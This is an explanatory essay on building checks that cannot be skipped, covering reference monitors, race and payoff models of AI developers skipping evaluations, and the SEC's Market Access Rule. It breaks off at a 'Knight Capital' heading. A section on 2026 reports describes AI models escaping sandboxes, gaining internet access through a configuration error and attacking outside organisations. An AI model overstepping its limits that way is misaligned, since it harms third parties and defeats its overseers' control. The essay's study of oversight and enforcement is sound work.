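# Safety checks that cannot be skipped: how to build them, test them and judge them

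## What separates a required check from one that cannot be skipped

A verification step is a test, review or proof that somebody should complete before taking a given action. For example, a pharmacist reads through a prescription before handing over the drug, and a bank gets a second signature before sending a large payment. A mandated check is a verification step required by a law, contract or company policy. The rule may not physically prevent anyone from skipping the check, and often the action goes ahead without it. A bypass is any way of taking the action without passing the check, whether people find it on purpose, find it by accident or have official permission to use it. A check is non-bypassable when every available route to the action goes through it, given stated assumptions about who might try to avoid it and what they control. Computer security engineers have worked on such checks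 since the early 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

In this invented case, with invented numbers, a developer has trained a new AI model and wants to serve it to customers. The developer must first run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could carry out severe harm or give serious help to someone else who would. The evaluation takes ten days, and each day of delay costs the developer $3 million, so the wait costs $30 million. A product manager with a launch date to meet wants to avoid the delay. What she has to do to avoid it depends on how the developer has set up the requirement.

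### One requirement at five strengths

A check required only by company policy is easy to skip. Someone can tell the engineers to launch without it, or everyone can forget it in a busy week. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks protective measures by effectiveness. Designing the danger out ranks highest, followed by altering the design, adding devices that control the danger, warning people about it, and finally signs, procedures and training. A written policy belongs in this last group, which NIST advises against relying on alone. NIST adapted the ranking from an older one in system safety and offers it as design guidance, not as a measured result.

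If every launch also needs a log entry saying who ran the evaluation and when, the manager can still skip the evaluation, but must then leave the entry blank, falsify it, or promise to fill it in later. This matters because somebody may read the log. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, discussed recording a breach instead of preventing it, and compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They doubted that the idea works well for computers, where a clever intruder can hide the breach by repairing the damage and changing the records. In their example of a useful record, an army that learns its battle plan has leaked can draw up another. A record helps when there is still something to put right, but a model that has been open to the public for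 a week has already answered whatever people asked it.

With inspection and fines, a regulator may visit, read the log and penalise the company. To launch without waiting, the manager now has to convince herself, and probably her boss, that a visit is unlikely or that the fine is bearable next to $30 million. Competition also affects that calculation. She may well decide to wait. But although the policy, the log and the fine can make her less willing to launch, none of them stops the machines from serving the model if she goes ahead.

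With a default refusal, the company's release tool blocks a launch if it finds no evaluation result. But the tool also offers staff a button marked "launch anyway", so an employee without a result presses it and launches. A control that warns users and lets them continue is a soft stop, and one that refuses is a hard stop. A refusal that the same person can override is a soft stop in practice, however strongly the on-screen message is worded.

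It matters a good deal what comes attached to the button. Saltzer and Schroeder listed conditions that a system might impose when somebody uses a high-level power to change permissions: nothing at all, an entry in a log, a day's delay, the agreement of a second person, or a signal from one particular designated person, which they likened to a court order. Apply these to the invented case. The log entry costs the manager a minute. The day's delay costs $3 million and still saves her $27 million. Only when she needs somebody else's consent does skipping the evaluation stop being her own decision. (An emergency override, a planned and recorded way to act without the normal check, raises this same question of who may use it.)

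The last arrangement has no button, and the serving machines load a model only if it arrives with an attestation. This is a signed statement that a named check was done on an exactly identified item, in this case the ten-day evaluation on this very model. To skip the check, the manager would have to forge the signature, persuade the evaluators to sign falsely, alter the software on the serving machines, or move the model to other machines that don't require an attestation. Each of these is possible in principle, but none can happen through forgetfulness, and a manager with ordinary permissions can't do any of them alone. Those two limits, rather than absolute impossibility, distinguish this arrangement from the other four.

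The step at which the machines load the model is the enforcement point, the place in a system where an action goes ahead or stops depending on the result of the check. NIST separates functions that make a decision from functions that enforce it. This distinction is useful because organisations tend to put their effort into deciding, and a developer can have excellent evaluators but no enforcement point. An enforcement point can also be a person rather than software. NIST allows for people as security mechanisms, so a guard at a door qualifies if the guard actually turns people away.

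### The reference monitor

The standard requirements for a trustworthy enforcement point come from work on a US Air Force problem, which was how to let people with different security clearances share one computer. Legitimate users who could write programs to take over the operating system were a greater worry than outsiders trying to get in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed that the system compare every attempt to reach a program, a file or a device with a list of what that user may do. The list can be pictured as a table, with users down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. A mechanism that makes this comparison is called a reference monitor, and Anderson set three requirements for it.

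A check that cannot be skipped must be tamper-proof: the people it checks cannot alter it. A car-park barrier fails if drivers can reach the switch inside the box. NIST extends this requirement to the data the mechanism depends on. In the invented case, protecting the data is likely to matter more than protecting the software, because if the manager can type "passed" into the file of evaluation results, she has no reason to alter the software that reads it.

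The check must always be invoked. A theatre that checks tickets at the main doors but not at the stage door fails this requirement. Anderson pointed out that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to verification. Suppose a developer exempts a demonstration server so that sales staff can show clients new models early. The exemption increases what has to be defended, because the server, its code and everyone who can change it are now part of the safety check and must meet the same standard.

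A check that cannot be skipped must also be verifiable, which for Anderson meant small enough to analyze and test completely. A reviewer can read one page of loading rules in an afternoon and know what they do, but nobody can do that with a whole operating system. Size matters especially for this kind of software because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, normal use does not reveal an error that opens an improper path. Normal users do not try such paths, so someone has to look for the error line by line, which is feasible only if there are few lines.

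Anderson also showed a real system failing all three requirements. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or print anything, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the reference monitor would answer that objection, but the monitor would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. The requirements are connected, since trying to meet one this way makes the system fail another. On resistance to tampering, Anderson only pointed to the number of penetration exercises that had succeeded against GCOS III.

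Later work on high-assurance systems, whose builders must give strong evidence of security, requires the mechanism to be non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof, or NEAT. The acronym appears in *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005), a paper on an architecture for computers that handle information at several levels of classification. Rushby (2008), in *MILS and the Central Role of Policy Architecture In High Assurance Security*, named the F-22 and F-35 fighter aircraft among the military systems that had adopted this architecture. "Evaluatable" means the same as Anderson's "verifiable", but NEAT splits his requirement that the mechanism always run into two. NIST defines a mechanism as non-bypassable if nobody can get around it, which rules out a locked gate in an open field. A mechanism is always invoked if nobody suspends it or turns it off, which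 rules out a gate that a porter props open.

NIST's glossary entry *general reference monitor concept* applies the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, not just those protecting files and passwords. A rule against serving an unevaluated model is such a constraint. The standard is demanding, however, and official guidance treats it as optional. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes the reference monitor, but according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a web copy of the entry, it is not in any of the baseline sets, even the one for high-impact systems.

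### Complete mediation

Anderson started from the mechanism and asked whether it always runs. Saltzer and Schroeder started from the action and asked how many ways there are to reach it. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. More generally, a system has complete mediation if every route to the protected action passes through an enforcement point. A museum that searches bags at the front door but leaves its loading bay open during deliveries lacks complete mediation.

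Gaps tend to be in less obvious routes, like the loading bay. Saltzer and Schroeder stressed that the principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as ordinary operation. In the invented case, the serving machines might require an attestation at every planned launch, while the script that engineers run to restore service after a crash loads whatever model is on the disk. That script lets engineers skip the evaluation, even though nobody designed it to, and somebody in a hurry will notice.

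Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of remembered results. Suppose a serving machine verifies the attestation on Monday and stores the answer to save time. If the evaluators find a mistake on Tuesday and withdraw their approval, the machine is still serving the model on Wednesday. Saltzer and Schroeder found a similar problem in one of their own designs. To avoid searching a long list of permissions at every step, the processor would search it once and keep a hidden copy of the answer. This was much faster, but removing a name from the list had no effect on programs already running unless the system also cleared all the copies.

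Complete mediation requires a designer to cover every route, including any that nobody thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder had a companion principle for those missed routes, which is to refuse by default and allow only what has explicit permission. Their argument is that mistakes are then easier to notice. If a tool permits only listed models and somebody forgets to list one, a legitimate launch fails and people soon complain. If the tool blocks only listed models, the same oversight lets an unevaluated model go out while everything appears to be working.

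### What the property does not give

"Non-bypassable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who might try to bypass the check and by which routes. Anderson wanted designers to begin by defining the threats, and his discussion of the Honeywell 6000 series shows why. He reported that its operating system had major flaws that would let a user with programming access subvert its controls. He also thought the same series could host a secure query system, in which users can only put questions to a database, as long as they had no way to write programs. Even the query system was exposed to a hidden entrance planted by someone who built or maintained the software, so he wanted all of those people vetted. He left user identification, physical protection of the equipment, security of communication lines and hardware reliability outside the concept.

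A usable claim about the invented case might therefore be that no member of the product staff, using ordinary company credentials, can serve the model from the company's own machines without a valid attestation. This claim is worth having, although it does not cover an employee who copies the model to rented computers, or the engineers who maintain the loading software. Widening it to "no one, by any means" would make it impossible to prove because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, a proof would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. They added that focusing narrowly on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the whole system.

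A check that nobody can skip may still be a bad check. A reference monitor compares each request with a list, and it enforces the list even if the list is badly chosen. Likewise, the serving machines will require the ten-day evaluation even if it consists of questions that any model would pass. NIST distinguishes a security policy, which states the behaviour that an organisation needs, from a mechanism, which is a means of getting it, and warns that a system can satisfy all its technical requirements and still not be secure. Strong enforcement also makes mistaken refusals more expensive. Under a written rule, sensible staff can ignore a test that keeps failing harmless models, and presumably some of the skipping in real organisations is of this kind. When the machines require proof, each mistaken refusal costs $3 million a day until somebody repairs the test.

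Finally, somebody always controls the trusted base, the components and people that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Calling them "trusted" doesn't mean they deserve trust. In the invented case, the base includes the evaluators, their signing key, the loading software, and everyone who can replace the key or change the software.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file. Answering this means checking whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on upwards. They described two ways to end this series. In a hierarchy, it ends with an administrator who can grant himself access to anything below, and nothing restrains him unless the designers add conditions such as a delay or a second person's consent. Alternatively, each file's own access list can determine who may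 alter that list. Then no superior can step in when the only authorised employee falls ill, and a mistake can leave a file that nobody can ever open again. A company that wants to be able to repair or update its evaluation requirement therefore has to give somebody the power to change it.

If the developer's chief executive employs the engineers who maintain the loading software, pays the evaluators and owns the machines, the check may be non-bypassable for the product manager but not for the chief executive. For the chief executive, it is still only a requirement in the company's policy, because an engineer can edit the code on request after a short wait.

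## Why competition wears down checks that can be skipped

The chief executive in the invented case can order an engineer to remove the evaluation requirement, and the obvious reason to do so is money. The amount at stake depends on the cost of waiting, the chance of getting caught, the damage a bad model might do, and what competitors do in the meantime.

### When skipping pays

Suppose that a firm cares only about profit. It will skip a check when the value of the time saved is greater than the chance of detection times the penalty, plus the expected harm that the firm would itself bear. Written out, the firm skips when

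S > pF + qL

where S is the value of the time saved, p is the chance that somebody detects the skipping, F is the fine, q is the chance of a defect that the check would have caught, and L is the firm's own loss from that defect.

The ten-day wait costs the developer $30 million, so S is 30. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of noticing a skipped evaluation and would then impose a $50 million fine, which makes the expected fine $5 million. Skipping also leaves a 2% chance, in this example, of a defect that would cost the developer $200 million in repairs and lost customers, which makes the expected loss from a defect $4 million. Skipping is therefore profitable, because it saves $30 million and has an expected cost of $9 million.

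To change this answer, a regulator would have to raise the fine from $50 million to $260 million or the chance of detection from 10% to 52%. A smaller increase in either one alone would have no effect on a firm that decides purely by this calculation, which would still skip the check if the fine were $100 million and the chance of detection stayed at 10%.

Competition raises S. If nobody else sold a comparable model, most customers would wait, and the ten days might cost the developer only $6 million. The developer would then run the evaluation, because skipping it costs $9 million. Once a rival is on the market, customers can go elsewhere, and the same ten days cost $30 million. The model is no safer and the law hasn't changed, but skipping the evaluation is now cheaper for the developer than running it.

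The calculation also leaves out damage to people outside the company. Suppose the same defect would do them $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $100 million, more than three times what the developer saves, but the developer won't count it unless a court or an insurer forces it to.

Experience is also slow to correct the mistake. If each launch has a 2% chance of a defect, a developer could skip the evaluation ten times in a row and still have about an 82% chance of never seeing a defect. By then, someone at the company will probably cite that record to argue that the evaluation was never worth ten days.

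### The same choice with a rival

Suppose the developer now has one competitor, with a similar model and the same evaluation to run. The table shows each firm's profit from a launch, in millions of dollars, after the fines and expected losses.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 50 each | Developer 30, rival 65 |
| **Developer skips** | Developer 65, rival 30 | 45 each |

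If the rival tests, the developer makes $65 million by skipping and $50 million by testing. If the rival skips, the developer makes $45 million by skipping and $30 million by testing. Skipping earns $15 million more either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip and make $45 million. If both had tested, each would have made $50 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require anybody to be reckless, since a developer whose managers would much rather test still makes $15 million less by testing.

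*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a more gradual version. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. In the extreme case, the companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth having, even counting all the rewards of being first.

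Developers launch more than once, though, which may give them a reason to keep testing. Suppose each firm tests for as long as the other has always tested, and skips forever once it learns the other has skipped. Cheating then brings in an extra $15 million once and loses $5 million at every later launch. Both firms will keep testing if they value each launch at 75% or more of the one before it. Secret skipping is harder to deter than open skipping, because if the rival discovers it one launch late, the cheating firm collects the extra money twice and the threshold rises to about 87%.

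These payoffs were chosen to produce the dilemma, and slightly different payoffs would not produce it. If skipping alone were worth $48 million instead of $65 million, each firm would prefer to test as long as it expected the other to test, and a believable promise to test might be enough to get both to do it.

### What the formal race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

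In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

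The model supports the worry about competition, but in some cases its rivals take every precaution. In the two-team example, halving the enmity removes the risk. The risk also disappears when µ is high enough, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In another version, where each team knows only its own capability, adding rivals can raise or lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the formula gives a 56% risk for two teams and 72% for five. At µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

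*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also to cause a disaster that harms both. When the states are very hostile to each other, one that is behind but could still win has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. The shared risk falls if that state catches up, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

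In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. In one of their numerical examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Slightly above 17%, the state that is behind can choose to stay out, and the overall risk drops.

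Self-interest can also favour restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. In a middle range, racing and holding back are both equilibria. When the hazard is high, holding back is the only equilibrium, and it doesn't require a regulator.

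This is the most hopeful of the models, but its firms count only their own lost profits, so a hazard that is low by that measure can still be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Information about rivals lets firms respond when one of them speeds up. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example choose only once, so they cannot respond this way, and telling them about their capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

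*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing labs with the same labs under a common rule. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%.

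These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs race, but it is more useful for comparing remedies if they do. In the model, when one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk across the industry falls much less than it would if all of them followed the rule.

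These results are all theoretical and assume players who calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

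Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. People were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but that result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers turned to both patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the results need to be replicated. Playing a short game is also very different from sitting on a company board. Still, if developers behave at all like the participants, a larger penalty may achieve less than the decision rule suggests, and knowing that a rival has tested may achieve more.

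### Reports of pressure on AI developers

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, published in the New York Times in September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. According to the copy of the report in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

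An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took such concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising them, had slowed some development, and was strengthening security in research and testing.

The account rests on messages that the reporters saw and on employees who spoke anonymously, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Even if the account is accurate, it shows OpenAI running the tests with weaker monitoring and perhaps less time, not skipping them. The check still wore down under a deadline, but a release tool that requires a test result would have missed this, because there would have been a result.

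It is also unclear how much competition is to blame for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have very bad security, though he thought other developers were not much better. People Matters reported that David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, blamed a culture of sprinting between launches. If one company does worse than rivals in the same market, its management must explain part of the difference. But Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, so OpenAI's management can't be the whole explanation.

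Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clearer example of competition changing a commitment. The policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

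The headline gives the commercial reason, but there is also a safety argument that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. In the two-firm game, the old pledge meant accepting 30 while the rival took 65, so it's easy to see why a company would stop promising that. The company could also do so easily, because the pledge was company policy that it could rewrite.

### The pauses of 2026

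AI developers sometimes slow down despite competition, as two did in the second half of 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic (August 2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

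OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and then fixed the previously unknown software flaws they found. OpenAI also announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

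These companies made real sacrifices while competing fiercely. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed paperwork in June to sell shares to the public, within about a week of each other. An eleven-day pause is about as long as the evaluation in the invented case. A leading developer can evidently survive a delay of that length, at least when its main rivals have had similar trouble.

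Most of this restraint, however, came after something had gone wrong. The August pauses followed attacks on outside companies. The September pause also followed a failure, an escape, but OpenAI said it had contained the escape, so the pause may have come before serious harm. The best example of a company acting in advance is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld before the public could use it. Even then, the decision followed a summer of incidents that had made the company more alert to what such a model might do.

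The decision rule predicts this pattern. Before an incident, the hypothetical developer puts the chance of a costly defect at 2% and skips the evaluation. If the fine and the chance of detection stay the same, testing becomes cheaper once that estimate passes 12.5%, which could easily happen after a bad enough incident. The pauses show that developers respond to danger they have seen, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer would accept the same delay after ten successful launches.

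They also do not show whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Later that month, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

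Liability, insurance and reputation should act earlier, because a firm can foresee a lawsuit without having suffered one. Suppose courts would make the invented developer pay for the $5 billion of damage to outsiders. Its expected bill would be $100 million, which makes testing much cheaper than skipping it. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters. If the developer would be bankrupt after losing $1 billion, its expected loss from a defect is only $20 million. Even with the expected fine of $5 million added, skipping the testing is still cheaper.

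Insurance could give developers a reason to run the evaluation if the insurer knew whether they had done so, because it could charge a developer that skipped it up to $100 million more. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and insurance makes skipping more attractive because the insurer now pays for the defect. Reputation also can't deter skipping if customers never hear about it. It rewards speed as well. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists a better reputation among the advantages of being first.

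### What a hard stop changes in the game

A hard stop with no override takes the decision away from the people under the most pressure. The company instead makes the decision when it installs the check, which is a better time because presumably more people are involved and no particular launch is at risk.

A hard stop solves the problem of skipped checks inside a firm, but the firm still has to choose to install it and keep it, and that choice has the same payoffs as before. If neither firm installs one, both skip the check and make 45 each. If only one firm installs it, that firm makes 30 and its rival makes 65. If both install one, each makes 50.

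A check that cannot be skipped may make that problem easier to solve, though. Two firms that could inspect each other's loading software would have much less to watch than if they had only promised to test, because that promise would need watching at every launch. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that rivals can sometimes keep a pact with no outside enforcer if the trailing rival gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is high, however, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the rivals falls within certain ranges.

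A joint agreement isn't enough if it doesn't change the incentive. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from going faster. The more dependable way to get from 45 to 50 is to require every competitor to install the check at the same time, as US regulators did with stockbrokers who had been giving clients unfiltered access to the exchanges.

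## A worked case: risk checks before stock orders

Only a registered broker can be a member of a US stock exchange, so anyone else, even a hedge fund, has to trade through one. Each broker's orders carry its identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier. If a customer buys $50 million of shares and can't pay, the broker has to pay for them. Brokers therefore have good reason to check, before passing on an order, whether the customer has enough credit, whether the price looks like a typing mistake, and whether the customer may trade that stock.

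These checks take time, and by 2010 computers were sending orders in thousandths or even millionths of a second. Some brokers had begun to let customers skip the checks. In November of that year the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 to stop this practice. The rule is usually called the Market Access Rule.

### How customers' orders came to skip the broker

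In the notice adopting the rule, the SEC (2010) described several ways for a customer to trade electronically. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's computers on the way to the exchange. With sponsored access, the customer uses the broker's identifier but sends orders straight to the exchange. Traders called sponsored access "naked" when the orders passed through no filter on the way. The broker then might not know what a customer was doing in its name, and had no way to stop it. Some brokers took the customer's word that it had its own checks.

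Sponsored access could be faster for customers, cost them less and help keep their trading strategies secret. Brokers could gain too. Exchanges charged lower fees to members that traded more, so a broker that pooled many customers' orders under one identifier could qualify for a discount.

The exchanges and the industry's own regulators had issued rules and guidance on electronic access, but these let a broker rely on the customer or an outside company to run the checks. In January 2010 the SEC approved a stricter rule for Nasdaq, one of the largest exchanges, but Nasdaq delayed it until 360 days after the approval. The rule would have covered only Nasdaq, so customers who disliked it could have sent their orders to another exchange.

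### The SEC's evidence

Naked access made up 38% of daily trading volume in US shares, according to an estimate by the research firm Aite Group that the SEC cited from the Wall Street Journal. Lime Brokerage, which commented on the proposed rule, gave a range of 10% to 38%, so the SEC's figure was at the top of that range. Even 10% would be a lot of trading without advance checks.

To show how quickly an error could grow, the SEC imagined a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000 in total. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker wouldn't necessarily lose that much, since some orders might not be filled and it could resell any shares it ended up with. Still, two minutes is not long for a person to notice a problem, work out which customer is causing it and cut off the connection.

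The SEC also cited real errors. In September 2008, Google's shares fell by as much as 93% after one market participant sent a burst of mistaken orders to an exchange. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The SEC presented these as failures of market access in general and did not claim that naked access had caused them, so they are better evidence for checking every order than for singling out naked access.

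The SEC knew of brokers that had refused to offer naked access because of the risk. It warned that, without a rule, competitive and economic pressure could force them to offer it. This was a prediction, since the SEC did not name any broker that had started offering it under such pressure. But the incentive was the same as in the two-firm game, where a careful firm loses business to a rival that skips the check. Wedbush Securities, a broker, similarly wanted some filters to apply to all orders, sponsored or not, so that nobody could gain speed by going without them.

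The SEC received 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported the rule's aim, including letters from brokers that would have to pay for it. This is as you would expect if firms were willing to check orders as long as their rivals had to as well. But it is easy to support an aim, and many of the same letters objected to the details.

### How the rule works

The rule requires a broker's systems to reject certain orders automatically before they reach the exchange. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and the system must refuse any order that would exceed them. It must also refuse orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that seem to be duplicates. One of the SEC's examples is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types in 2 shares at $2,000. Other checks cover legal requirements, such as a ban on a particular customer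 trading a particular stock.

Brokers must measure the limits by orders entered, not trades completed. Suppose a customer has a $1 million limit and its program sends 100 orders of $50,000 each within a tenth of a second. A broker that counts only completed trades may let all $5 million through because no trades have completed yet. A broker that counts orders will refuse the twenty-first, because the first 20 reach the limit.

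Goldman Sachs had suggested counting completed trades. The SEC refused, but as a concession to traders who cancel most of their orders, it lets a broker discount outstanding orders if a reasonable model predicts that only some of them will lead to trades. This makes the check less strict. If the model predicts that one order in ten will go through, a $1 million limit allows $10 million of orders, and if they all go through, the customer ends up at ten times its limit. The SEC told brokers who use such models to keep monitoring their accuracy.

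A broker can also divide a customer's limit between exchanges. With a $1 million limit and five exchanges, each exchange gets $200,000, and the broker can't move an unused part from one to another. This is simple and safe, since the check at each exchange doesn't depend on activity at the others. But the broker will refuse a customer's order for $300,000 of shares on one exchange even if the customer has bought nothing on the other four.

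The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks. It can buy the software from an independent company or use tools that an exchange provides, but only the broker may decide to change the settings. It can't use a system that the customer built or maintains, because the customer would then in effect be policing itself. This is Anderson's requirement that the people being checked can't alter the check. Customers may add stricter limits of their own. The one exception to the broker's exclusive control is that it can sign a written contract handing some of the legal checks, but not the credit limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better.

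Under the SEC's first draft, some orders could have reached the market without going through a broker's checks. Some trading venues, known as alternative trading systems, are not exchanges and can accept orders directly from customers who are not brokers. In the terms used earlier, the draft lacked complete mediation. The SEC knew about this gap and asked for comments on whether the venue's operator should run the checks. In the nine letters that addressed the question, no one argued for leaving the gap, so the final rule requires the operator to run them.

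These provisions govern which orders the machines let through. Under the rest of the rule, the broker must keep a written description of its checks, review at least once a year whether they work, and have its chief executive certify that they comply. This paperwork is meant to keep the checks in working order and make senior managers responsible for them, but it doesn't itself stop a bad order.

The architecture also depends on an ordinary legal duty, because the rule doesn't require an exchange to refuse an order that has skipped the broker's checks. Some commenters wanted the exchanges to run certain checks themselves, but the SEC kept the main responsibility with the brokers. The checks block a customer's order if it exceeds the customer's limit, but the broker controls them and could leave them out, like the chief executive in the invented case of the AI developer. A broker that does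 so risks only an inspection and a fine.

### Cost and delay

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114.4 million to set up and $112.9 million a year to run, or about $83,000 per broker at the start and $82,000 a year afterwards. Commenters gave much higher figures for the technology alone. One expected to pay $500,000 to $1 million a year. Another expected to pay either more than $1 million a year to an outside supplier or about $750,000 to build a system in-house. A third said more than $2 million a year.

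The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had nearly everything the rule required. It assumed that 95% of them would only need to upgrade their systems and that the other 5%, or 69 brokers, would build new ones. This explains only part of the gap, because the SEC put the technology cost of a completely new system at about $270,000. If those 69 brokers each had to pay $2 million a year, they would spend $138 million in total, more than the SEC expected the whole industry to spend. The commenters had an interest in making the rule look expensive, and both their figures and the SEC's were predictions.

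The more serious objection was delay. The SEC accepted that the checks would slow orders down, which could reduce trading and make it more expensive. Small firms were likely to suffer most. One commenter said some trading firms relied on programs that would stop working if their orders had to pass through a broker's systems first. The SEC answered that no broker could offer naked access any more, so none would have an unfair advantage. It also said the reduction in risk justified the harm to small firms. It gave no measurement of how long the checks would take.

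Brokers still competed on speed after the rule, but a broker that wanted faster orders had to speed up the checks instead of dropping them. Engineers have since built many of these checks into field-programmable gate arrays, chips that can be wired for a single task and handle orders faster than ordinary software. Simple checks, such as comparing a price with a limit, presumably suit this hardware better than complicated ones, so the pressure for speed may still affect which checks brokers choose.

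Trading firms could also avoid the delay of someone else's checks by becoming brokers, and the American Bar Association's securities committee expected some to do so. They would still have to run the checks, but on their own systems. The requirement of exclusive control gives much less protection in that case, because the firm sending the orders also sets the limits.

### Knight Capital

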